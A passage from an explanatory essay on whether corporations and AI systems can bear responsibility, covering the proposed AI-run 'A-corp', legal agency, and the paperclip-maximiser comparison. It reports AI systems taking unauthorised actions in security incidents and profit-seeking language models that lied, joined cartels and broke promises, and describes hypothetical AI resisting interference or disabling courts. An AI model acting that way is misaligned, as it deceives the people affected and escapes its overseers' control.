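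As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would be a legal person like any other corporation, but everything it did would have to carry a digital certificate that could be traced to its owners. Its top AI manager could grant limited permissions to other AIs. The manager would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because the company's money and computing power would be at stake. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources, and Arbel and colleagues expect that the survivors would each come to behave like a single agent. A-corps would require a change in the law, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

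The proposal doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious or having a sense of right and wrong. An A-corp would obey the law because breaking it would lose it resources, "even if none of the AIs managing it care inherently about lawfulness". The valve firm obeys the law for the same reason, and an A-corp has the same weakness. It can't lose more than it owns, so an A-corp with few assets has little reason to prevent a large harm. Its owners might have to pay for the rest of the harm, but Arbel and colleagues would hold them responsible only where they could reasonably have averted it. Requiring A-corps to carry enough insurance would help, for the same reason that full liability would help with the valve.

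An A-corp that sought only profit would be closer to the philosophers' profit-only firm than anything that exists now. It would have no fitter who wanted to make the repair and no engineer who said "we did this" when she read about sick children. But if its AI managers were like Opus 5.5, some of them might turn down a profitable plan. Arbel and colleagues also expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top managers, so it might not seek profit at all, even if its owners wanted it to.

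Fourie defends the general idea behind such proposals, that the law can treat something as an agent without settling whether it is a moral agent. He starts from Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty, which is all the law requires, and acting from duty. Corporations are the standard example of non-human legal agents, and an individual AI system would be a much more controversial one. Fourie thinks the question is becoming urgent because AI systems pursue instrumental goals that nobody gave them. He cites security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems took unauthorised actions that nobody has ascribed to a particular developer or to the company as a whole.

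An individualist could fairly object that in all these cases people built the system, set its task and left it unsupervised. Salviato's structural responsibility, for designing and maintaining the arrangements that led to a harm, applies well to them. A person who gives a capable system the single aim of making money and then ignores its reports, as the management did in the vending test, can hardly say that no human decided anything. Cases like the home network are harder, because the user reasonably trusted the app and each developer's system did only a small part. Making an A-corp liable would get the victims some compensation, but it wouldn't show that anyone, human or otherwise, was to blame.

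### Is a corporation a paperclip maximiser?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an imaginary, extremely capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without hating anyone, it turns first the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories, because nothing else matters to it. Bostrom meant the example to show that great intelligence can serve a pointless goal, and that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. Arbel and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they expect AI managers to guard an A-corp's assets.

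Several writers have said that corporations are already agents of this kind. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in a 2012 paper that corporations are artificial intelligent creatures that share the planet with people, and that people need to find ways to make them responsible members of society. In a 2017 talk called *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charlie Stross described corporations as very old, slow AIs that pursue profit instead of paperclips.

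The comparison describes the valve firm accurately, since the firm would even lobby to keep a law that lets it go on endangering people. But profit is a less arbitrary goal than paperclips. To make a profit, a firm usually has to sell people something they want, and it needs them to stay alive and have money, whereas the paperclip maximiser doesn't need people at all. Much of the valve firm's danger comes from gaps in the law, and closing them would bring its conduct close to what a decent person would choose. No fine would make the paperclip maximiser safe, because it wants money only to get more paperclips, and it would avoid or disable the courts if it could.

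The standard objections to comparing corporations with AI concern real corporations. The AI-safety site Arbital argued that corporations lack most of the abilities that would let a single mistake in setting their goals kill everyone. In a 2018 video, *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles accepted that a company is somewhat like a very capable AI, but pointed out that its ideas can be no better than the best idea that someone in the company has and the others recognise. A company can hire a thousand chess players and still lose to one good chess program. It also can't speed up its employees' thinking the way an engineer can speed up a program.

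This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that living with corporations has prepared people for a superhuman AI, but it has little bearing on whether a corporation has values or deserves blame. A stupid swindler has the same bad values as a clever one, and the pricing program, which can only pick one of 15 prices, pursues only one goal, just as Bostrom's machine does.

Two other differences between real firms and the paperclip maximiser matter more here. Real firms are less coherent, because departments compete and managers protect their bonuses. To that extent, a real firm may have no single final end to approve or condemn. Firms are also made of people, who can refuse, protest or go to the newspapers. Neither Bostrom's machine nor a pricing program has employees who might do that.

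Language models complicate the comparison, because they are the most capable AI systems that anyone has yet told to maximise profit, and they don't behave much like the paperclip maximiser either. Some lied, joined cartels and broke promises for a few dollars, while others given the same kind of instruction refused, even though nobody was watching who would have stopped them. Stross was probably right that an organisation can pursue a goal that no one in it would defend. But the paperclip maximiser has only one goal because its inventor stipulated it, whereas people who set up a firm or give a task to a language model have to make it single-minded themselves, and so far they have often failed to keep it that way.
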